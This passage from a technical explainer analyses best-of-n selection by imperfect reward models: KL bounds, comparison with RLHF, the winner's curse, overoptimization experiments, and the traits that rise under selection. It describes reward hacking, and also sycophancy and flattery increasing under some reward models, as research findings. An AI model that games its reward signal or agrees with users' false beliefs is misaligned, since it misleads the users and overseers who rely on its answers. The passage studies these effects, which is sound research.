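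Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, use KL divergence as the scale for predicting how much selection by a score will improve quality as people rate it. At a divergence of d nats, they approximate the gain as

A√d + Bd

A depends on the covariance between human-rated quality and the score. B measures how the relation between quality and score bends as selection moves towards high scores, so a positive A with a negative B means the gain starts to level off. When both were estimated from repeated human ratings of summaries, translations and stories, they predicted the gain on held-out items better than A alone. The approximation is limited to gentle selection and was checked up to 0.10 nats, which best-of-2 already exceeds when scores don't tie.

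### When outputs repeat or tie

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that ln n − (n − 1)/n is an upper bound on the KL divergence between best-of-n and the original model, which researchers had long treated as its exact value. Their simplest counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Best-of-n returns the better one with probability 1 − 0.5ⁿ. This is at most double the original probability of 0.5, so the divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases.

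The exact probability of an output under best-of-n is Fⁿ − F₋ⁿ, where F is the share of base-model outputs that score no higher and F₋ is the share that score strictly lower. In the notebook problem from the first section, treating the answers with a subtraction error as one output, this gives:

| Output | Proxy score | n = 1 | n = 2 | n = 4 | n = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtraction error | 0.30 | 10% | 1.0% | 0.01% | about 0 |
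| One line, ends at 100 | 0.70 | 45% | 29.3% | 9.1% | 0.01% |
| Goes through 116, ends at 90 | 0.80 | 27% | 37.0% | 36.1% | 4.2% |
| Worked out, ends at 100 | 0.90 | 18% | 32.8% | 54.8% | 95.8% |

The share of outputs with the right answer, 100, falls from 63% to 62% at n = 2, then rises to 64% at n = 4 and 96% at n = 16. The wrong answer, 90, first becomes more common because it beats the one-line solution, then rarer because it loses to the worked-out one. The KL divergence at n = 16 is 1.52 nats instead of 1.84. As n grows, the model almost always returns the worked-out solution, so the divergence can never exceed 1.71, the logarithm of 1/0.18.

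The formula's accuracy depends on how likely the model is to repeat an output. If no single output has a probability above δ, Beirami and colleagues show that the formula is too high by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. It is therefore nearly exact when n²δ is far below 1, as it often is for long free-form answers. For prompts with one dominant answer, such as "What is the capital of France?", they found the formula far too high at around 20 draws from Google's Gemma model.

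The true divergence can also grow in steps. One constructed case has five possible outputs, and the best one has a probability of only 1 in 10,000. The divergence levels off early, then starts rising again when n is around 10,000, as the best output starts to appear among the samples.

Ties matter most with pass/fail scorers. If 20% of a model's programs pass a test suite and ties are broken at random, best-of-n returns a random passing program when n is large. The divergence stays below ln 5, or 1.61 nats. As n grows, the frequency of any other trait approaches its frequency among passing programs, because all passing programs get the same score.

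### How it compares with training on the same score

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses a reward model to change the language model itself. The usual objective is the average reward r minus a penalty for moving away from the base model:

average r − β × KL

A smaller β allows a larger move. If training could reach the best possible distribution, it would multiply each output's probability by exp(r/β) and rescale the results to add up to 1. Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024) prove this in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* by rewriting the objective as a constant minus β times the KL divergence between the trained distribution and the reweighted one. The objective is therefore highest when the two distributions are the same.

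The ideal result of training is also a form of selection, but its fitness function is an exponential of the raw reward, whereas best-of-n uses a power of the quantile. The change in a trait's average is again the trait's covariance with relative fitness, which is now exp(r/β) divided by its average.

Best-of-n is the ideal result of training when the reward is ln U and β is 1/(n − 1), because U^(n−1) = exp((n − 1) ln U). Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2025) derive this equivalence in *BOND*, with a small correction for repeated outputs. They interpret best-of-n as avoiding bad outputs more than seeking outstanding ones, because the logarithm rises steeply at low quantiles and flattens near the top. Going from the 1st percentile to the 10th adds 2.3 to ln U, compared with 0.1 for going from the 90th to the 100th.

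With any other reward, the distributions differ, though often not by much. Gui and colleagues found the distribution with the highest win rate for a given KL divergence. It is the ideal result of training with U itself as the reward, and its weights are proportional to exp(cU) for some constant c. At the same divergence as best-of-2, this distribution wins 67.6% of comparisons with the base model, while best-of-2 wins 66.7%. This gap of under one percentage point is the largest for any n. At n = 16, the gap is about 0.01 points.

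Reweighting by exp(cU) also closely matches best-of-n on the rate of fabricated citations. At the divergence of best-of-2, reweighting gives a rate of 6.1%, compared with 6.0% for best-of-2. At the divergence of best-of-16, the rates are 7.8% and 7.4%.

Reward models output raw scores, however, and training normally uses them directly. *Sample, Don't Search* derives, under strong assumptions, that best-of-n approximates exponential reweighting by the raw reward, with a strength that grows roughly as √(2 ln n). If scores are normally distributed, exponential reweighting at 1.84 nats raises the average score by 1.92 standard deviations, and best-of-16 raises it by 1.77. A trait that has a correlation of 0.3 with the score then rises by 0.57 standard deviations under reweighting and 0.53 under best-of-16.

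The match is worse when one output scores far above the rest. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* gives an example and proposes a less abrupt selection rule.

The example in that 2025 paper has three outputs with probabilities of 0.75, 0.20 and 0.05 and rewards of 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820. Best-of-2 returns the third output 9.8% of the time and raises the average reward from 0.086 to 0.145. Exponential reweighting at the same KL divergence returns that output 15.7% of the time and raises the average reward to 0.174. Best-of-n uses only the ranking of the rewards, so the size of the third output's lead doesn't affect how often best-of-n returns it.

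In *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026) work out when the match with raw rewards is exact for single-token outputs. Rewards must have a maximum, and outputs must become exponentially rarer as their reward falls below it. The raw reward is then a rescaled ln U, which agrees with the result of Sessa and colleagues.

Yang and colleagues prove a more general theorem for long outputs. They assume that the model draws each token independently and that the reward is a sum over tokens. They let the number of draws grow as exp(mδ), where m is the number of tokens and δ is the KL allowance per token. As m grows, the divergence between best-of-n and the ideal result of training, divided by m, goes to zero. Balasundaram and Rameshwar extend this to models in which each token depends on a limited number of earlier ones.

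These theorems give limited support for practical values of n. With an allowance of 0.1 nats per token, a 100-token answer requires about 22,000 draws. The total divergence also may not vanish even if the divergence per token does. Simulations by Yang and colleagues are more encouraging. With randomly generated probabilities and rewards over more than 1,000 outputs, the divergence between the two methods stayed below 0.01 nats for every n up to 1,000. With fewer than 10 outputs, it stayed below 0.5 nats.

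Actual training may fall well short of ideal reweighting. Choi and colleagues trained a model with direct preference optimization, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers, and got about half the gain that ideal reweighting would give at the same KL divergence. Best-of-n results are therefore a safer guide to the direction in which training changes a model than to the size of the change.

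Training on the winners repeatedly can also have the same effect as using a larger n. Sessa and colleagues point out that best-of-n applied to the outputs of best-of-n is the same as best-of-n² applied to the base model. If a model learns to reproduce its best-of-2 outputs perfectly in each of eight cycles with the same scorer, the result is best-of-256. With the scorer that values references, the first cycle would cut fabricated citations from 10.5% to 6.0%, but by the eighth they would have risen to 46%.

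## When does choosing by an imperfect score lower true quality?

Drawing more candidates lowers true quality only if higher-scoring outputs are worse on average somewhere in the range of scores that winners come from. An extra candidate changes the result of best-of-n only when it outscores all the others. If expected quality never falls as the score rises, the new candidate is on average at least as good as the answer it replaces. A very inaccurate scorer can therefore be harmless, while one that is right about nearly all outputs can still lower quality if it is wrong about the few it scores highest.

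Harm can mean that quality falls below what a smaller n would have reached, or below the base model's average, in which case a single unselected answer would have been better.

### The winner's curse

Even when choosing by score does not lower true quality, the winner's score overstates its quality, because part of a winning score is usually due to error. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2025), in *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization*, describe this as a general problem with optimizing against a model of the true objective, since the optimization exploits the model's prediction errors. The term "winner's curse" comes from auctions in which all bidders estimate the value of the same item, and the highest bid tends to come from someone who overestimated it. Researchers who study managerial decisions call the effect post-decision surprise or the optimizer's curse.

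In the simplest model, the score is quality plus independent noise, and both follow normal distributions. A reward model normally gives the same output the same score every time, so "noise" here means error that varies from output to output without any relation to quality. The expected quality of an output with a given score is then

average quality + (score − average score) × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise))

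*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) proves this formula. The fraction is the regression coefficient of quality on score, because the covariance of quality and score equals Var(quality) when the noise is unrelated to quality. Heritability, as breeders use the term, is the same kind of ratio.

If quality and noise both have a standard deviation of 1, half of the selected answer's above-average score reflects real quality. Best-of-16 then returns an answer that scores 2.50 above average and is 1.25 better than average. Best-of-1,000 returns one that scores 4.58 above average and is 2.29 better. The amount by which the score overstates quality nearly doubles, from 1.25 to 2.29, but quality keeps rising. If the variance of the noise triples, only a quarter of the above-average score reflects real quality, but best-of-1,000 still improves quality by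 1.62.

An engineer who knows the fraction can remove the disappointment by shrinking every score towards the average. This corrects the forecast but doesn't change the choice, because shrinking all scores by the same factor keeps them in the same order.

If a score's error is independent of quality, choosing by that score can't bring average quality below the base model's, whatever the error's distribution. For any given error, a better answer gets a higher score and is at least as likely to be chosen. The chance of being chosen therefore never falls as quality rises, so the covariance between quality and relative fitness is zero or positive. By the Price equation, that covariance is the change in average quality.

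### Errors with heavy tails

Independent error can still make a large n worse than a small one. Suppose quality follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the scorer measures it exactly for 99% of outputs. It gives an enormous bonus to the other 1%, which are chosen without regard to quality. The bonuses vary so much in size that the largest one in a batch decides the winner. A winner with a bonus is no better on average than a random draw, so the average quality under best-of-n is 0.99ⁿ times the average under an exact scorer.

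| n | Exact scorer | Scorer with rare bonuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.99 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.50 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 1.23 |
| 256 | 2.83 | 0.22 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | about 0 |

Quality peaks at about n = 22 and then falls back to the base model's average. Nearly all of the highest-scoring outputs have a bonus, so a very high score does not indicate how good an output is.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general version for a procedure that keeps only outputs scoring above a threshold, assuming that the error is independent of quality. Heavy-tailed errors take extreme values much more often than normally distributed ones. If the error is heavy-tailed and its tail is sufficiently heavier than that of quality, the average quality of the surviving outputs returns to the base model's level as the threshold rises. If the error's tail instead shrinks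 faster than any exponential, as a normal tail does, and quality has no upper limit, average quality rises without limit.

To find out which case applies to real scorers, Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, one built on Pythia 1.4B and Starling 7B-alpha. Starling's scores for 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model looked roughly normal. The Pythia-based model's scores for random strings of tokens also looked roughly normal, while Starling's scores for random strings were ambiguous. A search found token sequences with unusually high Starling scores, but the Llama model would produce the best of them with a probability of about e^−1340, so best-of-n would never find it.

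These results are reassuring only about heavy-tailed errors. Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors, but they don't show that the errors are independent of quality, and Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that independence seems to fail in practice. If errors depend on the output's content, true quality can decline seriously even when the distribution of scores looks normal. For example, if a reward model keeps rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping, its highest-scoring answers may all be too long.

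### The experiment by Gao, Schulman and Hilton

Measuring a decline requires knowing the true quality of many thousands of outputs, and human ratings on that scale are expensive. Gao and colleagues therefore used a large reward model, with 6 billion parameters, in place of human raters. This "gold" model scored the answers in 100,000 pairs, and the higher-scoring answer in each pair was labeled as preferred. The researchers held back a tenth of these comparisons for testing and used the rest to train smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. In the main experiments, a base model with 1.2 billion parameters generated answers, best-of-n selected the one with the highest proxy score, and the gold model scored the selected answer.

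The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Averaged over prompts, the gold score followed

R(d) = d(α − βd)

where R is the gain over the base model and d is the square root of the KL divergence, which they computed as ln n − (n − 1)/n. The coefficient α is the initial slope, and β determines how quickly the curve bends down. It peaks at d = α/(2β), with a gain of α²/(4β).

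Gao and colleagues tried several formulas and chose this one when they had data only up to n = 1,000, a divergence of about 6 nats. They then ran best-of-n up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats, and the formula predicted the new results well. This is the best evidence that the curve does more than summarize the data used to choose it, because a good fit to that data is normally less impressive after trying several formulas.

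Overoptimization was weaker with larger proxies, and both coefficients changed smoothly with the number of parameters. More training data also helped, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Replacing the 1.2-billion-parameter base model with a 6-billion-parameter one reduced the gain from selection, since the larger model's answers were already better. True quality peaked at almost the same divergence for both models.

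Individual prompts don't follow the average curve. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", a proxy with 12 million parameters selected these answers:

| n | Selected answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A ramble about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A description of a tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A definition of a bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
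| 30,000 | A definition of a pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The gold score rises, falls and rises again. The gold model also rates the pothole above the sponge, the riddle's usual answer. Gao and colleagues say that their setup leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people want. Selection by a real reward model also involves that mismatch, so the experiment probably understates the problem.

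They ran the same test with reinforcement learning, which fitted a different formula:

R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

This formula can't be right close to the base model, where its slope is infinite. At larger distances, reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach its peak and to decline from it. In theory, the ideal result of training should nearly match best-of-n at the same divergence, but actual training can also change a model in ways unrelated to the reward, which adds divergence without changing either score. At equal proxy scores, the two methods' curves were much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached the higher peak. A divergence that is safe for one method is therefore a poor guide to what is safe for the other.

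### Why the curve bends

Gao and colleagues attribute the two coefficients to different kinds of error. Ordinary noise makes α smaller than the proxy score would suggest. They think the decline, and so most of β, comes from outputs unlike the proxy's training data, where its scores stop tracking quality. Their formula for normally distributed noise supports this division, because such noise can't produce a decline. The pessimistic selection rule in *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) is one response to this kind of reward hacking.

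A simple assumption about the scorer yields almost exactly their curve. Convert each output's score quantile into a normal score z, the value that a standard normal variable has at the same quantile. The median has z = 0, the 84th percentile has z = 1 and the 99th has z = 2.33. Now suppose the expected quality of outputs at z is a parabola,

az − bz²

with a and b positive. Quality rises with the score up to z = a/(2b) and falls beyond it. The gain from best-of-n follows in four steps.

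1. The winner's average quality is a·E(z) − b·E(z²), with both averages taken over winners.
2. In the base model, E(z) = 0 and E(z²) = 1, so its average quality is −b. The gain is therefore a·E(z) − b·(E(z²) − 1).
3. For large n, the winner's z is close to √(2 ln n), and d² is close to ln n. So E(z) is roughly √2·d, and E(z²) − 1 is roughly 2d².
4. The gain is roughly √2·a·d − 2b·d².

This is d(α − βd) with α = √2·a and β = 2b. The third step is crude, and at practical values of n it overstates both terms:

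| n | d | E(z), exact | √2·d | E(z²) − 1, exact | 2d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.35 | 1.77 | 1.92 | 2.41 | 3.67 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 3.24 | 3.44 | 9.63 | 11.82 |

The approximation overstates the linear term by 8% at n = 16 and 6% at n = 1,000, and the quadratic term by 52% and 23%, so it makes overoptimization look worse than it is. With a = 1 and b = 0.2, it puts the peak at n = 61 with a gain of 1.25. The exact peak is at about n = 110, with a gain of 1.41.

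Fitting α and β, as was done in the experiment, removes most of this error. With the same a and b, the curve d(1.448 − 0.373d) passes within 0.01 of the exact gains at n = 2, 4, 16, 100 and 1,000. Extrapolated to n = 60,000, it predicts a gain of 0.85, and the exact value is 0.81. A parabola would explain both the formula and its success in the advance test. The fitted coefficients are close to √2·a = 1.41 and 2b = 0.40, so they can be used to approximate the underlying parabola. Averaging over prompts with different parabolas preserves the form, because the gain is linear in a and b.

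In this example, quality starts to fall at z = 2.5, which only 0.6% of the base model's outputs exceed. Best-of-1,000 nearly always picks one of these outputs. Someone checking the scorer on a few hundred ordinary answers might see only one or two of them, and would find that higher scores mean better answers.

The good match doesn't prove that real scorers follow a parabola, since other shapes could produce similar curves over this range. A parabola also falls without limit, but answer quality has a lower bound, so the real curve must level off for very large n.

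### Can quality turn more than once?

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, claim a much more general result. Their theorem covers methods that shift steadily towards higher scores as a parameter increases, such as best-of-n with increasing n. For any bounded measure of true quality, it states that average quality either moves in one direction throughout or turns exactly once. This allows four curves:

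- quality rises throughout;
- quality rises and then falls, the usual pattern of reward hacking;
- quality falls and then rises, which they call reward grokking;
- quality falls from the start.

As stated, the theorem is false. Take a scorer for which true quality is 0 below the median score, 1 between the quantiles 0.5 and 0.99, 0 from there to 0.9999, and 1 above that. The average quality under best-of-n is

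0.99ⁿ − 0.5ⁿ + 1 − 0.9999ⁿ

| n | Average quality |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 |
| 8 | 0.92 |
| 500 | 0.06 |
| 50,000 | 0.99 |

Quality peaks at n = 6, reaches its lowest point at about n = 463 and then rises again, so it turns twice.

The mistake is applying a theorem by the mathematician Samuel Karlin to a function that changes with n. The rate at which average quality changes with n is the average, over winners, of quality × (1/n + ln U), where U is the score quantile. The second factor is negative for low quantiles and positive for high ones, so the product changes sign once. Under Karlin's theorem, if a fixed function of U changes sign once, its average over winners changes sign at most once as n grows. But this product isn't fixed, because it changes sign at U = exp(−1/n), which rises from 0.37 at n = 1 to 0.998 at n = 500.

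The missing condition is that true quality changes direction at most once as the score rises. Then, for any level c, quality minus c is a fixed function of the score that changes sign at most twice. The best-of-n weights satisfy a stronger form of Karlin's condition, which ensures that average quality minus c also changes sign at most twice as n grows, with the signs in the same order. Because this holds for every c, average quality can change direction at most once. The parabola above meets the condition on true quality.

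A second problem is how Khalaf and colleagues determine which of the four curves occurs. They use whether quality is rising or falling at the lowest and highest scores. The slope at the top does determine what happens at very large n, but the slope at the bottom doesn't determine what happens first, because best-of-n starts from the whole range of outputs. The change from n = 1 to n = 2 depends on the covariance between quality and the score quantile over all outputs. Suppose quality rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 over the lowest tenth of scores and then falls in a straight line to 0 at the top. By their rule, quality should improve before it declines, but it drops from 0.50 at n = 1 to 0.37 at n = 2 because the covariance is negative.

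The missing condition matters in practice because Khalaf and colleagues use the single turning point to justify HedgeTune, which looks for the n at which the slope of average quality is zero. With two turning points, this search could find the low point instead of the peak. Two turning points may be rare in averages over many prompts, where opposite errors partly cancel. The sponge riddle suggests that they are less rare for a single prompt, although one sequence of winners is weak evidence about an average.

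Their experiments do show the familiar rise and fall in true quality as n grows. In one, they deliberately built in the error by drawing 60,000 responses to a single prompt and making the proxy score equal true quality except among the top scorers, where quality fell as the score rose. Average quality under best-of-n rose and then fell, as it must with this kind of error.

The other experiment used learned proxies. Khalaf and colleagues started with 12,600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, already generated by a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters, and used an established reward model called AlpacaRM as the gold standard. They trained proxies with only 44 million parameters on between 10,000 and 80,000 comparisons, including versions with 25% label noise to imitate disagreement between human raters. They then tested the proxies on 800 prompts. In the runs that showed reward hacking,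 the gold score peaked and then declined as n grew. They note that if a proxy conflicts with the gold model from the start, the best policy is to use the base model without selection. Proxies this small are much weaker than the reward models in current use, so the experiment is better evidence for the shape of the curve than for the value of n at which the gold score would peak with current reward models.

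### Current reward models

Two studies from autumn 2026 used newer models. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) studied how the best achievable gain depends on the amount of training data, for which the original experiment had found no clear formula. Their gold model was a Llama-based reward model with 70 billion parameters. The proxies were Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The test used 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each.

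They first derived an upper limit for an idealized case in which quality follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a divergence of K nats, the gain can't exceed

σ √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The first part of the limit, σ√(2K), would apply even to a perfect scorer. The second part comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt, and in this idealized case the data contain no information about any others. Even the best of 2pM draws from a normal distribution lies only about √(2 ln(2pM)) standard deviations above the mean. Extra selection is therefore wasted once K exceeds roughly ln(pM).

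In the experiment, the highest gold score reached at any n did grow roughly in line with √(ln M). For the smallest proxy, this formula explained 99.2% of the variation between ten trained models. A formula with ln M explained 99.0%, too small a difference to show which is better, but growth in proportion to M or √M fitted much worse. The results for the larger proxies favoured √(ln M) more clearly. Increasing M from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √(ln M) only from 2.5 to 3.6, so each further improvement requires much more data.

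The trend also held when label noise changed a third of the preferences and when Aouad and colleagues replaced best-of-n with exponential reweighting. The gold scores weren't normally distributed for the four prompts they examined, so the formula seems to work even when its assumptions aren't met.

Their theory predicts a limit on the gain but no decline. Their proof that the limit is nearly reachable uses a scorer that gives each response its expected quality given all the comparisons. Choosing by this score can't reduce expected quality, and the winner's true quality is, on average, no lower than its score. With this ideal scorer, too little data would make the gain level off. A decline requires scores that differ systematically from what the data justify, as they may when a reward model extrapolates from familiar answers to unusual ones.

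In *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) studied mathematics and programming problems, where true quality is whether the answer is correct. They applied six reward models, all ranked highly on the RewardBench 2 benchmark, to an existing collection of 10,000 answers per problem, covering 2,878 combinations of a problem and a language model.

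In their analysis, best-of-n succeeds if the highest-scoring correct answer beats the highest-scoring wrong one. Going from one candidate to two raises accuracy if a correct answer outscores a wrong one more than half the time. For very large n, only the upper tails matter. If both groups have normally distributed scores, the group with the larger spread eventually wins, even if its average is lower. Accuracy therefore rises and then falls when correct answers score higher on average but wrong answers vary more. The best wrong answer catches up with the best correct one at roughly

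n* = exp( (μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²) )

where μ_c and μ_w are the average scores of correct and wrong answers, and σ_c and σ_w are the standard deviations. Under these conditions, the probability that an answer with a given score is correct also rises and then falls as the score increases. It turns only once, so the corrected version of the single-turn theorem applies.

The pattern in the averages and spreads turned out to be common. In the three settings for which Yano and colleagues give details, all six models scored correct answers higher on average, and five of the six gave wrong answers the larger variance in every setting. In an analysis by individual problem, 71% of cases had both properties, so normal distributions would imply an eventual decline in most of them. Yet overall accuracy kept rising up to the largest n tested:

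| Reward model | Problems | n = 32 | n = 1,024 | n = 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | All | 33.5% | 37.9% | 39.5% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | With reward hacking | 15.7% | 15.3% | 4.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | All | 31.5% | 33.7% | 34.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | With reward hacking | 19.0% | 16.4% | 5.7% |

The severe falls in the second and fourth rows call for some caution. These rows include only problems on which reward hacking occurred, so they were bound to show a decline. A batch of 8,192 answers also usually contains the highest-scoring of the 10,000 available, so accuracy at that point depends largely on whether that one answer is right. The rows do show that the average can rise even when more candidates make success much less likely on some problems.

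One reason for the gap between 71% and the rising average may be that n* is often larger than any practical number of candidates. For answers by Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the first Skywork model's average scores and variances give an n* of about 125 on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and about 25,000 on MATH, a harder set. These figures are rough because they use averages over many problems. The formula is also very sensitive to its inputs. Lowering the variance of the wrong answers on MATH from 12 to 11.5 would raise n* from 25,000 to over 200,000.

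Another reason may be that the scores aren't normally distributed. In a test on one set of answers to MATH problems, a normal distribution fit the wrong answers' scores acceptably for 45% of problems with one Skywork model and 9% with another. Even a distribution that looks nearly normal in the middle can have a thinner or thicker upper tail, and for large n the outcome depends on that tail.

Ordinary accuracy tests of reward models have the same limitation, because they mostly compare typical answers. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) reports a related failure in training. Generative reward models, which write their judgments as text, did better on fixed tests if they reasoned before judging than if they gave only a verdict. This advantage usually reversed when the researchers trained language models against the reward models.

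## Which unintended traits rise along with the score?

In best-of-n experiments, bold text and lists have become more common as n rises, while sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering the user) has risen in some cases and fallen in others. Researchers can use the covariance formula to predict the direction and size of each change if they have measured the trait and the score on the base model's own answers. Few have done this, and most have instead run the selection and reported what changed.

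### Making a forecast

A forecast for one scorer and one trait takes five steps.

1. Sample a pool of answers to each of several hundred prompts from the base model, with the same temperature and instructions as in normal use.
2. Score every answer, and measure the trait without using the scorer, for example with a word count or a classifier.
3. Within each prompt, rank the answers by score and calculate how often each would win a batch of n.
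4. Average the trait with these winning chances as weights, subtract its ordinary average, and average the difference over prompts.
5. Draw fresh answers, run best-of-n on them, and compare the result with the forecast.

For the third step, take a pool of m answers with no tied scores. The answer ranked r from the bottom wins a random batch of n with probability

C(r − 1, n − 1) / C(m, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. It wins when the other n − 1 members of the batch all come from the r − 1 answers below it.

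Suppose a user states a false belief and the pool contains eight answers. Those ranked second, fifth and eighth from the bottom agree with the user. The forecast is:

| n | Winners that agree with the user |
|---|---|
| 1 | 37.5% |
| 2 | 42.9% |
| 4 | 55.7% |
| 8 | 100% |

The last figure depends entirely on the top-scoring answer, so a pool this small is useless for n = 8. Averaging over many prompts makes the forecast much more precise. With 64 answers to each of 500 prompts, a forecast for n = 16 is about as precise as an average of 3,900 equally weighted answers. If half the answers have the trait, the standard error for those 500 prompts is less than one percentage point.

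Since the formula is an identity, a failed forecast would mean that the pool was too small, the base model ran under different conditions, or the trait was measured poorly. If a classifier mislabels 10% of the answers that have the trait and 10% of those that don't, regardless of score, the measured change shrinks by a fifth. A classifier that mistakes a friendly tone for agreement can show a rise in agreement when only the tone has changed.

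The forecast also doesn't show whether the scorer rewards the trait itself. A researcher can test this with matched pairs, which are two versions of an answer that differ only in the trait. If the version with the trait consistently scores higher, the scorer rewards the trait directly. If the two versions score about the same and the trait still rises under selection, the rise is a correlated response.

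### Sycophancy

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia come closest to testing such a forecast in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. They used factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or disputes a right one. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers with an instruction to support the user's view and 64 with an instruction to put accuracy first. They scored all 128 with three public reward models of 0.4 to 7 billion parameters. Under each model, the agreeing answers had the higher mean reward for 30–40% of prompts.

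They then divided the prompts by which kind of answer had the higher mean reward, and ran best-of-n with a different language model and without the special instructions. As forecast, sycophancy rose with n on the prompts where agreement had the higher mean reward and fell on the others.

The experiment did not test the size of the change, because the formula requires the base model's rate of agreement, which can't be estimated from a pool of half agreeing and half correcting answers. The instructions may also have changed more than agreement. Shapira and colleagues point out that answers written to support the user may sound more encouraging or less hesitant, and they did not control for length or strength of sentiment. The later success with ordinary answers makes the measurement more credible, but agreement and an encouraging tone may also occur together in those answers.

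A gap in mean reward is also not quite the right quantity for best-of-n, which uses only the ranking. For two draws, the formula reduces to

change in rate = p(1 − p)(2P − 1)

where p is the base model's rate and P is the probability that a random answer with the trait outscores a random answer without it. Suppose half the answers agree with the user and half correct the user. All the correcting answers score 0. Nine in ten agreeing answers score 1, and the tenth scores −20. The agreeing answers have a mean of −1.1, which suggests that selection will favour correction. But an agreeing answer wins 90% of the comparisons, so best-of-2 raises agreement from 50% to 70%. Ranks within each prompt would have been a better basis for the forecast, and the same 128 scores could have supplied them.

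If the scorer favours correction on 60–70% of prompts, best-of-n may well reduce sycophancy on average. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found this in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, using the reward model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2. They sampled 32 answers per prompt from a version of Claude 1.3 trained only for helpfulness. As n rose from 1 to 32, the selected answers less often gave in to a user's false belief or repeated a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. The reduction was larger when the researchers added a request for truthful answers to the dialogue that the reward model scored.

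Flattering feedback seems to behave differently. Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, cite the same Claude experiments as showing that it rises under best-of-n, and they also found a rise themselves. They had the language model OpenChat-3.5 comment on 300 poems, with the user claiming to like the poem, claiming to dislike it, or giving no opinion. GPT-4 then judged which comments were more positive. When UltraRM, a 13-billion-parameter reward model, scored the comments, the gap in positivity between those for users who claimed to like the poem and those for users who claimed to dislike it widened as n rose towards 32. A general preference for warm comments would have made both sets warmer and left the gap roughly unchanged, so UltraRM's ranking seems to have depended on the user's stated opinion.

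The people whose judgments are used to train such scorers seem to reward agreement directly. Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of answers in terms of 23 features, then used a regression to predict which answer people had preferred. When the other features were equal, an answer was more likely to win if it matched the user's beliefs, and also if it was truthful. No single feature changed the probability by more than about 6 percentage points. The effect of agreement could still partly reflect something that accompanies it and that the 23 features miss. A reward model trained on these choices would probably reward agreement directly too, though the regression doesn't show this.

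### Formatting

Matched pairs work better for formatting than for any other trait, because an experimenter can remove formatting without changing the words. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) made 200 such pairs for each of several features and recorded how often a scorer preferred the version with the feature. A scorer unaffected by the feature would prefer that version 50% of the time.

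| Scorer | Bold | List | Emoji | Exclamation mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5% | 75.8% | 86.8% | 80.5% |
| FsfairX-Llama-3-8B | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15% | 28.5% |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 98% | 50.5% | 55% | 34.5% |

All three scorers reward bold text directly. The second also favours lists but penalises emojis and exclamation marks.

In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues applied best-of-n to answers from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, using four reward models they had trained. With all four, answers with bold text and answers with lists became more common as n grew. With a reward model they had deliberately trained to reward both features, the share of answers with bold text rose from 42.8% to 51.9% and the share with lists from 57.1% to 64.4%.

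These increases look modest next to the scorer's preferences in matched pairs, where it chose bold text 83% of the time and lists 80% of the time. The answers in a matched pair differ only in the formatting being tested. Real candidates also differ in content, and a small bonus for bold text often won't make up for a worse answer. Many prompts also contribute nothing to the change. For example, a request for five countries that start with S nearly always produces a list, and a yes-or-no question hardly ever does.

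Another of the four reward models was trained on data without any examples of the features. It scored the list version higher in only 51% of matched pairs, yet lists still became more common as n grew. If the model did not reward lists directly, their rise was a correlated response, perhaps because thorough answers tend to contain them. But with 200 pairs, the result is compatible with a true rate from about 44% to 58%, so a small direct reward remains possible.

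### Length

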